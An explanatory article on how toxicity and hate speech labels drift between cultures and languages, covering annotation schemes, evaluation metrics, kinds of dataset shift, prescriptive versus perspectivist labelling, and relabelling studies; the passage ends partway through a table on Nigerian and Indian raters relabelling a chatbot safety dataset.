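# How toxicity labels shift between cultures and languages, and what this does to cross-lingual test scores

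## How toxicity labels are made and what label drift means

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether people would find a text toxic, which usually means insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful. Online platforms use these programs to moderate far more posts than their staff could read. Toxicity has no sharp boundary. Hate speech normally means an attack on a group, while toxic or offensive language also covers rudeness towards a single person. In practice, most test sets use the terms almost interchangeably, as Bell and colleagues (2025) note in *Translate, then Detect*, a comparison of toxicity detection methods across 17 languages.

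The correct toxicity label for a post is whatever a chosen group of people decided, since toxicity cannot be measured independently of human judgement. People in different countries do not always agree, so when a classifier built on one community's judgements is used in another language, the correct label may change along with the words. This change is called label drift.

### From posts to a decision

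Developers start by collecting posts, such as tweets, video comments or messages from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They then write an annotation scheme consisting of a definition, a set of categories or a scale, and instructions for annotators. *D3CODE* (2024), a collection of offensiveness judgements from eight regions, has a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the participants also received a written definition of the top of the scale, which covered "profanity, strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" meant to insult a person or group. The other half used their own idea of what is offensive.

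Annotators, often paid workers from crowdsourcing websites, apply the scheme, and several of them label each post. In *D3CODE*, every participant rated 40 items, and every item received ratings from at least three people in each region, 24 in all. The researchers mixed in five control questions that nobody could reasonably call offensive and dropped anyone who failed one, which left 4,309 participants. Such checks catch careless annotators but do not change the annotation norm, the shared sense of what counts as offensive that annotators bring with them and that written instructions never fully replace.

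Most classifiers need one label per post, so developers usually take the annotators' majority vote. If two out of three annotators call a post toxic, the training set records it as toxic, just as if all three had agreed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, treats this step as an assumption that needs checking. Majority voting makes sense when annotators are trying to measure the same quantity and disagree because some posts are harder to judge, but much less sense when they disagree because some annotators are consistently stricter than others.

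The developers then train a language model on the labelled posts. The model has already learned general patterns from a large body of unlabelled text, and the developers now adjust its internal parameters until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The trained model approximates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given a text x. For toxicity, p(toxic|x) is the share of the relevant population that would call the text toxic, so a post that nine people in ten would call toxic has a value of 0.9.

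The finished classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a post counts as toxic. A post that scores 0.6 comes down if the threshold is 0.5 but stays up if it is 0.8. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts.

### The usual measures of success

Developers test a classifier on posts that human annotators have labelled and that were not in its training data. Suppose the annotators labelled 100 of 1,000 test posts as toxic, and the classifier flags 120 posts, including 80 of those 100.

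Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the classifier and the annotators agree, here 94%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 90%, so accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when toxic posts are rare. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the annotators also called toxic, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of the annotators' toxic posts that the classifier caught, here 80 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73, and it is low if either one is low. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

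The last measure, AUC, is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate (recall) against the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. Bell and colleagues used AUC for most of their comparisons because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. They switched to accuracy when they used a large language model as a judge, since the model returned a label but no score.

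In all five measures, a "mistake" is a disagreement with the people who labelled the test posts, which matters a good deal when those people live in another country.

### Two routes into a new language

There are many labelled toxic posts in English and a handful of other languages. In most others, developers have few or none, so they borrow from English in one of two ways.

Cross-lingual transfer means training a classifier in one language and using it in another. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of how language models handle unfamiliar data, describes the common procedure. Developers take a model trained on unlabelled text in many languages, train it further on labelled examples in one of them, typically English, and then apply it to the others without any new labels. This works because the model represents similar meanings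 in at least somewhat similar ways across languages. Multilingual BERT, a well-known model of this type, transferred what it learned from English labels to languages with different scripts, but it had systematic trouble between languages with different word order, such as English and Japanese.

In translate-then-classify, a translation system translates a comment from, say, Spanish into English, and an English classifier scores the translation. Bell and colleagues found that this often works better than using a classifier trained on other kinds of data.

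A developer can also translate in the opposite direction, turning the labelled English posts into, say, Thai and training a Thai classifier on them. Each translated post then has an imported label, which the source community gave and the developer kept unchanged. A local label comes from annotators in the community where the classifier will be used. Importing labels is cheap, but it assumes that Thai readers would have voted the way the English-speaking annotators did. The two other routes make the same assumption less visibly, because a classifier trained on English labels learns the annotators' judgements, and even a flawless translation of the incoming post leaves those judgements in place.

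### Label drift, covariate shift and label shift

In research on toxicity across languages, the phrase "label drift" comes from the introduction to *Translate, then Detect*. Bell and colleagues list reasons why toxicity detection should be harder to transfer between languages than other classification tasks: slurs and taboos that lack equivalents, posts that switch between languages, and spellings that users distort to escape detection. They add that toxicity labels are subjective and shaped by culture, which creates "potential label drift when transferring across languages". The paper does not measure this drift. Its ten test collections contain different posts in different languages, and measuring drift requires two communities' labels for the same content.

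*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution p(x, y) of texts and labels in training and the one in use. The joint distribution can be factored as p(x) times p(y|x) or as p(y) times p(x|y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | An example with toxicity |
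|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of texts | p(y\|x), the judgement of any given text | A classifier built on Wikipedia talk pages moves to football fans' tweets, which are shorter and full of slang. |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | p(y), how common toxic posts are | p(x\|y), what toxic and harmless posts look like | A classifier built on data with one toxic post in ten moves to a quiet forum with one in fifty. |
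| Concept shift | p(y\|x), the judgement of a given text | p(x), the mix of texts | Annotators in two countries read the same posts, and a joke about someone's mother is toxic in only one of them. |

Covariate shift can make a classifier much less accurate, because the new texts may be very different from its training data. But the correct label for any given text stays the same, so a better model or more varied training data can in principle correct the errors.

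Label shift can change a classifier's precision without changing how well it separates toxic posts from harmless ones. The classifier from the earlier example catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 40 of every 900 harmless ones. On the quiet forum, where 20 of every 1,000 posts are toxic, it would catch 16 of those 20 and wrongly flag about 44 of the 980 harmless posts. Its precision would drop from 67% to about 27%, but its AUC would stay the same.

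Concept shift differs from the other two kinds of shift because a classifier can reproduce everything it learned and still be wrong by the new standard. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, traces it to mismatches between annotators, such as two professional translators trained in slightly different conventions. His example from toxicity detection is the reclaimed slur. Some speakers use a word such as "queer" to disparage a minority, while members of that minority use it among themselves without hostility, so even human annotators struggle to judge a sentence containing it unless they know who is speaking. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three to handle. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that it is hard because the change happens outside anything the model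 has seen, so no method can be robust to it in general, and any remedy needs new information about the changed judgements, such as fresh labels.

Label drift between two communities A and B is concept shift with the community as the thing that changes. For the same content x,

p_A(toxic|x) ≠ p_B(toxic|x).

If nine in ten people in country A call a post toxic and three in ten do in country B, the majority label changes from toxic to not toxic. A smaller drop, from nine in ten to six in ten, is also a concept shift, but a majority vote hides it because the post is labeled toxic in both countries.

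Holding x fixed matters in this definition because a real move from English to Korean changes the topics, the style and the frequency of abuse all at once, and perhaps the judgements too. Hupkes and colleagues call a simultaneous change in p(x) and p(y|x) a full shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that such cases were "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Studies of drift avoid this problem by giving the same posts to annotators in several places, so any difference has to come from the annotators, their instructions or the translation.

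Hupkes and colleagues also note that if the same example has one label in training and the opposite label in the test, it is unclear what the model should do. One answer is to supply the missing context. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, so the labels no longer conflict once the model knows which product is under review. Similarly, a classifier could receive the audience's country along with the post, though someone would still have to collect the labels for each country.

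Researchers use "label drift" and "label shift" in conflicting ways, so it helps to check the formula each time. Label shift usually means a change in p(y), how common each label is. González and colleagues list seven other names for this, among them "target shift" and "distribution drift", and remark that many writers use "shift" and "drift" interchangeably. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) and Holistic AI's *Step 1*, a guide for companies that monitor their models, both use "label drift" for a change in p(y). *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (2020) instead uses it for a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed, which is the sense that fits toxicity across cultures. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in p(y|x) "label shift", though they acknowledge that others call it concept shift.

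### Why two sets of labels can differ

A difference in p(y|x) between two datasets does not by itself show that two cultures disagree. In an invented example, a football fan's post gets the reply "Great analysis, you donkey." All three annotators in country A label the reply toxic, while two of the three in country B label it not toxic. This difference could have arisen in four distinct ways.

The annotation schemes may differ. The instructions in A may ask for any insult aimed at a person, and those in B only for attacks on a group defined by religion, race or sex. Annotators could then agree about the donkey and still give opposite labels. Such mismatches are common in multilingual work because teams build datasets separately and for different purposes. Bell and colleagues list this as a limit of their own comparison, since some of their test sets mark hate speech and others mark toxicity.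 *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) argues more generally that datasets set the practical boundaries of categories such as misogyny, and that these boundaries may not match across languages or platforms. Giving both panels the same instructions would fix the mismatch, although the instructions would still have to keep their meaning in translation.

Perhaps the schemes match but the annotation norms differ. Both panels read the same definition and understand the joke, but in B football fans trade insults like this all day without offence, whereas in A calling a stranger an animal is a real slight. González and colleagues mention a form of concept shift that fits this case, in which the line between positive and negative moves along a continuous scale. Two countries might rank a hundred posts in the same order from mild to vicious but draw the line at different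 points, so that labels change only for the posts between the two lines, most of them mild insults. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), a hate speech dataset that combines images with text, Chinese annotators marked about 63% of the items as hate speech and American annotators 51%. That gap is consistent with a difference in norms, though two percentages alone cannot rule out other causes.

Perhaps some of the annotators misread the post. An annotator in B may take "great analysis" as sincere, or may never have met "donkey" as an insult for a clumsy player. Slang, sarcasm and local references all cause such misreadings, and they trouble classifiers too. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) reports that explicit abuse carries over well between languages, while expressions that depend on social or historical background do not. Researchers try to catch misreadings by letting annotators say that they don't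 understand. *D3CODE* had an option for "I do not understand this message", and in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), whose annotators in several countries labelled the same English posts, "I don't know" made up about 3–7% of the raw answers. These options don't catch annotators who misread a post without realising it, such as someone who takes sarcasm as sincere.

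Labels from two countries may also differ only by chance, because small groups of annotators can disagree even when their members share a background. This is called panel noise. If 60% of people in both countries would call a reply toxic, a random panel of three produces a toxic majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, so two such panels disagree about 46% of the time. Panels of eleven would still disagree 37% of the time. If 95% of people would call a post toxic, two panels of three disagree in fewer than 2% of cases. Panel noise is therefore greatest on contested posts, the same posts where a difference in norms would appear. To separate the two, the study of English posts compared agreement between pairs of countries with agreement between randomly formed groups of annotators. Closely related countries agreed more than the random groups did, and culturally distant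 countries agreed significantly less, which chance alone would not explain.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a complementary check, which is whether individual annotators give the same answers on repeated trials. Its example is the sentence "You're being ridiculous." Two annotators with different thresholds for offence will label it differently, but each will repeat their own earlier label. When a sentence's meaning depends on missing context, both annotators' labels will vary between trials. An annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but tends to miss it will keep giving labels that conflict with their own standard. A stable threshold is a personal taste, and it becomes an annotation norm only when many people in one community share it.

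Only the difference in norms is label drift. The other three can also make p(y|x) look different in the data, so the formula needs conditions: annotators must use the same scheme, understand the post, and be numerous enough for chance differences to average out. Differences in norms are hardest to separate from differences in understanding. "Donkey" may be a much harsher word in one language than in another, and a literal translation then changes the force of the insult. If readers of the two versions disagree, it is partly because they read different insults, and whether to count that as a change of norm or a failure of translation is to some extent a matter of choice.

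### Three views of the problem

People who work on these classifiers disagree about how to interpret such differences. Some hold that one definition of toxicity should apply in every language, so local annotators who depart from it are making errors that should be corrected. Others hold that the judgement of the affected community determines whether a post is toxic, so local labels are correct and an imported label is at best a guess. A third group thinks that norms explain little of the problem, and that classifiers do worse in other languages mainly because translation is poor, labelled data are scarce and the datasets do not match. The first two groups disagree largely about who has the authority to decide that a post is harmful, and whether a majority that finds an insult harmless can decide this for the person who received it. Researchers can test the third position, mainly by measuring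 how much disagreement between countries remains once the labelling schemes match, the annotators understand the text and the panels are large, and whether this exceeds the disagreement between neighbours.

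## The case for one definition of toxicity in every language

Supporters of a single definition argue that when a platform uses labels to decide which posts to remove, a label should record whether a post breaks a stated rule, not how annotators feel about it. Suppose both panels in the football example had worked from a rule against attacks on people because of their religion, race or sex. "Great analysis, you donkey" isn't such an attack, so the panel in country A would have been wrong to call it toxic, however rude its members found it. If the rule had covered any insult to a person, the mistake would have been country B's. Under either rule, clearer instructions and more training should bring the panels closer to agreement.

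On this view a label depends on the rule r as well as on the text x. If both panels apply r faithfully, then

p_A(toxic|x, r) = p_B(toxic|x, r),

and there is no label drift, even if people in the two countries go on disagreeing about how much the reply hurts.

There is also a moral argument for a single definition. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with a slur against a small minority, a local majority vote would label it harmless, and members of that minority would get less protection at home than abroad. A fixed rule protects them regardless of local opinion. It also makes removals easier to appeal, because a user can argue that a post doesn't meet written criteria but can hardly prove that two out of three annotators were wrong to find it offensive.

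Using one definition of toxicity in every language lets researchers compare figures across languages. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to apply Twitter's policy on hateful conduct to 540,000 tweets in eight languages, with three annotators per tweet. On average, about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Classifiers did especially badly on non-European languages. In a simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. If each language team had used its own definition of hate, nobody could have told whether Arabic was harder to moderate or its annotators were counting different things.

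### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) is the standard account of this choice. In the descriptive paradigm, developers ask annotators for their own views and treat their answers as a detailed survey of beliefs. In the prescriptive paradigm, developers write one belief into the guidelines and ask annotators to apply it whether or not they share it.

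In a descriptive dataset, disagreement between annotators may reflect a real difference in beliefs, which the developers want to capture, or an annotator's error, and they can't tell which from the labels alone. In a prescriptive dataset, disagreement always means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, so the developers can correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. The view that differences between countries are failures of instruction applies the prescriptive paradigm across borders.

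Röttger and colleagues do not rank the two paradigms but argue that the choice should depend on how the data will be used. They conclude that a platform enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive data, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset developers choose neither paradigm. They reviewed eleven English datasets on abuse and rated only two as fully prescriptive. One dataset that they placed between the two paradigms gave annotators eleven detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which each annotator had to decide alone. Even so, 48 of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of the field, kept only a majority label, which suits only data labeled under one shared interpretation.

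Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to show how much the instructions matter. They took 200 English tweets from an older hate speech collection, half labeled "hateful" and half not. The original three annotators had split two to one on every tweet, so these were hard posts to label. The researchers recruited 60 annotators in the UK, randomly assigned them to three groups of ten men and ten women, and gave every group the same tweets in the same order.

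| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) corrects agreement for chance. It equals (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. One answer was much more common than the other in this experiment, so P_e was already about 67% in the descriptive group, and the observed agreement of 73.9% was only a little higher.

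The control group matters most for the case for one definition. Its members read that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members, which is about as much instruction as annotators get for many datasets. They agreed with each other no more than people who simply gave their opinion, while annotators given detailed guidelines agreed more. So if annotators in two countries disagree while using the same one-sentence definition, a supporter of one definition could reasonably say that they hadn't been properly instructed.

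But every annotator was in the UK and every tweet was in English, so the experiment cannot show that guidelines work equally well across cultures. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) offers some evidence that they can. Its annotators, who included Spanish and Urdu speakers, followed shared guidelines, and all the language groups labelled the same 510 tweets in English translation. Agreement across the groups reached a kappa of 0.79. The annotators had also discussed culturally specific terms, though, and the translation may have softened the insults most likely to divide them.

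### Relabelling existing data

If mismatched instructions cause much of the apparent disagreement between languages, then relabelling old datasets under one definition should change many labels. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explain the Flag* to get test data in English, French and Greek. They used the United Nations definition, under which hate speech attacks or disparages people because of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity or gender. Ordinary insults don't count. They drew 1,600 tweets from existing datasets and recruited 18 annotators from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. Three annotators judged each tweet independently, answering yes, no or unsure.

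| Language | Tweets | Old and new majority labels agree | Krippendorff's α among new annotators | Tweets with both a "yes" and a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 66% | 0.54 | 29% |
| French | 400 | 57% | 0.74 | 10% |
| Greek | 600 | 72% | 0.65 | 22% |

The old French labels match the new ones 57% of the time, barely better than the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin. A classifier that reproduced the new labels perfectly would therefore score only 57% accuracy against the old ones.

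The mismatches differed by language. The Greek collection marked offensive language in general, so many of its positive tweets were rude without targeting anyone's identity. In English, a significant number of tweets labelled negative were clearly derogatory towards a group. For French, the paper's discussion of limitations describes aggressive tweets that didn't meet the UN definition, but its appendix suggests that the original labels were narrower than the new ones.

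These figures support the claim that labels in different languages often measure different things. They don't isolate the effect of the definition, because the annotators changed too, and Liartis and colleagues acknowledge that some old labels may be errors. Nobody had the same tweets labelled in two countries. α (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) was lowest in English, so experienced annotators using a shared definition still disagreed a lot.

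Dataset builders have rarely tried to use a common standard. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the hate speech laws of 14 countries, the policies of 14 platforms and 38 papers presenting datasets in 20 languages. Only 66% of the papers defined hate speech, 16% checked their definition against national law, and three referred to the platforms' rules. Annotators in different languages are unlikely to apply the same rule when a third of the papers never state one. The survey also found no universally accepted definition among governments. All the countries except the United States regulate hate speech, each in its own way, so supporters of a single definition cannot take it from existing law and have to choose one themselves.

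### A platform's worldwide rules

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, applies its *Community Standards* "to everyone, all around the world", and the US English version is the primary document. Under its *Hateful Conduct* policy, Meta removes direct attacks on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, caste, sex or disability. The donkey reply mocks one fan's football analysis, so it is not hateful conduct in any country, but a post comparing a nationality to donkeys might be.

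Meta handles local law separately from its worldwide rules, following steps described in its *How we assess reports of content violating local law*. When a government reports a post, reviewers first check it against the worldwide rules, and if it breaks them, Meta removes it everywhere. If not, lawyers check whether the request is valid and whether the post is illegal in that country. Meta then weighs the request against human rights standards, asking for instance whether a restriction is necessary and whether a narrower one would do. If the request passes, Meta hides the post in that country only and notifies the user. According to Meta's *Locally Illegal Content, Products, or Services*, the user faces no other penalty.

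Meta's *Case studies* describes two examples from August 2026. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded restrictions on 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to overseas political organisations and activists. Meta found that none broke its rules, temporarily restricted 23 in Vietnam and did not restrict the other 77. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator listed 183 accounts and pages. Meta removed 92 under its worldwide rules and restricted the other 91 inside the country. Meta reports that local law in a few countries requires it to restrict some content automatically and at scale.

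This arrangement keeps one label per post. A page that Meta hides in Vietnam still complies with the worldwide rules, and a developer could record its legal status in a separate column for each country without retraining the main classifier. However, the arrangement does little to account for local norms. The Vietnamese demand came from a ministry that wanted to restrict its critics, so it does not show what Vietnamese readers find toxic.

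### Whose norms the rule carries

One objection to a single definition is that it applies one region's norms worldwide. Moderation practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) wanted consistency, but many thought that companies' global policies mostly reflected Western perspectives. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) cites research by Shahid and Vashistha, who argue that such moderation systems label acceptable speech in non-Western countries as harmful and miss speech that is harmful there.

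In January 2025, for example, Meta revised its rules. The old rules banned insults about mental health aimed at people with protected characteristics. The new ones allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". Announcing the changes just before Donald Trump's second term as US president, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called the recent elections "a cultural tipping point towards once again prioritizing speech", as Gizmodo reported. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds and that makes binding decisions on individual posts, noted that Meta was rolling the changes out globally, according to News Sniffer's *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*. A political change in one country altered the correct label for some posts in every language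 at once, which is concept shift without any move between communities.

Defenders reply that the old and new wordings are public, so the Board could criticise the revision and researchers can work out which old labels are now wrong. Röttger and colleagues count this visibility among the main advantages of prescriptive annotation, because people can challenge a written belief. A majority vote among crowdworkers also reflects norms, and these are harder to trace. More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* don't report who the annotators were. A developer who distrusts a company's rule can start from an international text instead, as Liartis and colleagues did. The defenders are persuasive about transparency, but transparency doesn't give people outside the United States any more say in the wording.

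### Words that still need local judgement

Another objection is that even a detailed rule takes judgement to apply. Meta's policy bans comparing protected groups to animals "culturally perceived as inferior", so a reviewer has to know how people in a given country regard donkeys. Facebook acknowledged in *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* (2019) that words affect people differently depending on their community and language. Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators have only their own judgement where guidelines have gaps, and there is evidence that supplying a definition reduces regional differences without removing them. Even with trained annotators and a single policy, Tonneau and colleagues found only moderate agreement at the boundary between hateful and other tweets. Liartis and colleagues counted from 27% to 64% of their English tweets as hate speech, depending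 on how they resolved borderline cases.

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, tested how people outside Facebook read its rules. They asked Arab users to share posts that Facebook had deleted. Most of the 448 posts they collected were about the conflict between Palestine and Israel. Ten Arab annotators judged each post, first against Facebook's standards and then by their own opinion. About 60% saw no violation, and 71% saw no need to remove the posts.

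Defenders answer that a worldwide rule can still rely on local people to judge how words are used locally. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes one way to do this. Meta defines a slur the same way everywhere, but regional teams propose the words for each market, meaning a region or community, after collecting at least 50 examples of how people there use the word. Meta also hires Spanish speakers from Mexico, not Spain, to review Mexican posts. However, Meta told the Oversight Board that it bans slurs worldwide but decides market by market which words count as slurs, and the Board found it unclear whether a slur on one market's list was also banned elsewhere. Lists also work better for single words than for sarcasm or allusion.

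Defenders of a single definition could say that Facebook misapplied its own rule to the Arabic posts, which is a reason to train moderators better. Users also volunteered the posts, and people are more likely to submit deletions they consider unfair. The gap between 60% and 71% helps the defenders a little, since it suggests that some annotators found violations in posts they would personally have left up. But the study cannot show whether Facebook's moderators or the annotators misread the rule. Finding out would require a second panel from another region, with the same training, to judge the same posts.

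### Agreement on a rule that may be wrong

High agreement, such as the prescriptive group's kappa of 0.78, shows that annotators understood a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good one. A rule that labelled every post containing a swear word as toxic would produce near-perfect agreement in any language, but it would remove friendly banter and leave polite racism alone. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing which belief to encode can ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

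Defenders of a single definition can concede that it doesn't guarantee correct labels, but they argue that a majority vote doesn't either, particularly when the majority shares a prejudice against the people under attack. They would rather have legislators, platforms and affected groups debate the definition in advance than have three annotators decide what counts as toxic for each post. Annotators who disagree with the definition can join that debate, and in the meantime their labels still record whether each post meets it.

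## The case for labels set by the people affected

A written rule against slurs doesn't settle which words are slurs. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hate speech datasets, points out that "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation for "Pakistani" in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK. The Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. Supporters of local labels conclude that whether a post is offensive depends on its audience, so people in the place where it is read should decide its label.

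On this view, p_A(toxic|x) and p_B(toxic|x) describe the judgments of two different groups of people, so neither can be used to correct the other. If football fans in country B laugh at "Great analysis, you donkey", an annotator in country A who calls it toxic hasn't noticed anything the fans missed. Stricter instructions could make B's annotators agree with A's, but a classifier trained on those labels would delete jokes that nobody in B minds.

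Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, make a related argument that members of the group a statement targets should judge whether it is harmful, because they would suffer most of the harm and probably know most about it. The second reason weakens if outsiders can learn the context, but the first still holds. As some evidence for the second, Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than annotators without that background.

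"The people affected" can mean everyone who reads a post in a given place, or only the group it attacks. The two groups often agree on whether a post is toxic, but the most serious objection to local labels concerns cases where they disagree.

### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the practice of keeping annotators' differing judgements instead of reducing them to a majority vote. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. They object that a majority vote presents the larger group's opinion as objective fact. They extend the argument beyond matters of taste, since doctors grading ovarian cancer slides also agree poorly, with a kappa of 0.25.

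Perspectivism has a weak and a strong version. Under weak perspectivism, developers collect many judgements per item but still reduce them to one label, for instance by a weighted vote or a discussion. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no question, so that a majority can be statistically significant. Under strong perspectivism, developers keep every judgement while they train and test the model. The simplest method is to include one copy of each post per annotator. If two of three annotators call a post toxic, the training data contains two copies labelled toxic and one labelled not toxic. Developers can also train the model to predict the split itself, or give it a separate output for each annotator.

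For label drift, the strong version lets one post carry both a Nigerian and an Indian label. Basile and colleagues admit that this costs more, doesn't fit standard training methods and complicates testing, because there is no longer a single correct answer to score against.

Fleisig and colleagues built a model that uses individual annotators' judgements to find cases where the majority may be wrong. One component predicts which group a text could harm. Another predicts how an annotator would rate the text from 0 to 4, given their demographic details and answers to a survey about online experiences. Together, they predict the likely ratings of people in the targeted group. Compared with a model given only the text, this reduced the average error from 0.88 to 0.69 points for individual ratings, and by 22% for the combined ratings of target group members.

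Keeping the annotators' judgements doesn't always help. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 English posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on almost half the training posts. In 43% of the test posts that split them, every annotator chose either hateful or offensive, so they disagreed only about severity. Annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Of the pairs who disagreed on these posts, 58% shared more than half of their highlighted words, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation.

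Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers: one on majority labels, one on the split between annotators, and one with a separate output for each annotator. All three were right about 80% of the time on unanimous posts but only 55–58% on split ones. The third did worst on split posts, though it was less confident in its mistakes when annotators had disagreed about severity. They conclude that developers need to address the problem earlier, by changing how they collect labels.

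That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The scores measure agreement with the majority label, which perspectivists reject as a standard, and a two-to-one vote might have gone the other way with three different annotators. The third classifier also averaged its outputs before answering, which cancels out much of what it had learned about annotators who disagreed with the majority. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group, in tests on 40 datasets in 18 languages. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers more than 110 works.

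### Who wrote and labelled the existing data

If local judgement matters, it also matters whose judgements developers already have. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found 75 available hate speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages. English accounted for 29 of them, or 39%, down from 100% in 2016. The newer survey *Web(er) of Hate* covers 135 datasets in 36 languages and found no such decline in English dominance, possibly because the two surveys searched differently.

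Counting by language hides differences between countries, so Tonneau and colleagues also used location data to estimate where the authors of the tweets lived.

| Language | Tweets with a known country | Countries that dominate the datasets | Examples of under-represented countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,116 | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | 247,408 | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
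| Spanish | 13,273 | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

Some of this skew was deliberate. The largest Arabic dataset, for example, sampled users in Jordan and its creators said so, whereas creators of English datasets almost never mentioned a country. The English figures are also the least certain, because the researchers could determine the location of only 8% of posts in the English datasets.

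These figures show who wrote the posts, not who labelled them. About two thirds of the Arabic and Spanish datasets reported where both the posts and the annotators came from, and the origins at least partly matched. None of the English datasets reported both, and many named only the crowdsourcing website that supplied the workers. In one well-known collection of English tweets, 48% of the workers were from Venezuela. English labels therefore may not record American or British norms. Often nobody knows whose norms they record, which is arguably a worse problem for anyone who wants to import them.

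The gap extends well beyond hate speech. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual test collections containing 242 datasets. Counting each dataset once for every language it covers, 56% were translated from English and 36% were written in the language itself. Only eight of the 51 collections described their annotators' backgrounds. Tests of safety or toxicity were rare, about 25 by the same count, and almost none were in languages with few digital resources.

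Some researchers have started to collect local labels. *AfriHate* (2025) provides hate speech and abuse data in 15 African languages, all labelled by native speakers who know the local culture. It reports that platforms in the Global South leave abuse up and also remove harmless posts because of keywords taken out of context, and it attributes both failures to the lack of such data and the exclusion of local communities. But local annotators can only label the posts they are given. Researchers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* often used existing toxicity tools to pick posts for annotation because they had little money. Posts that only local readers would find toxic may therefore never reach the annotators.

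### Nigerian and Indian raters relabel a Western dataset

Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025), in *DIASAFETY-CC*, had volunteers from Nigeria and India relabel the 1,095 test dialogues of DIASAFETY, an English dataset that they describe as labelled by Western raters. Each dialogue has one user message and one chatbot reply, labelled safe or unsafe. Three volunteers from each country labelled every dialogue and wrote a short reason for each label. They used the original guidelines, which count a reply as unsafe if it is toxic, agrees with a toxic message or gives advice reserved for professionals. A country's label was the one most of its three raters chose, and the combined label was "unsafe" if at least three of the six raters said so.

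| Category of dialogue | Dialogues | Unsafe in the original | Unsafe after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised expertise, such as medical advice | 259 | 36% | 81% |
| Agreement with toxic messages | 294 | 49% | 80% |
| Ignoring a risk | 193 | 49% | 89% |
| Biased opinion | 221 | 44% | 99% |
| Offending the user | 128 | 55% | 96% |
| All | 1,095 | 46% | 88% |

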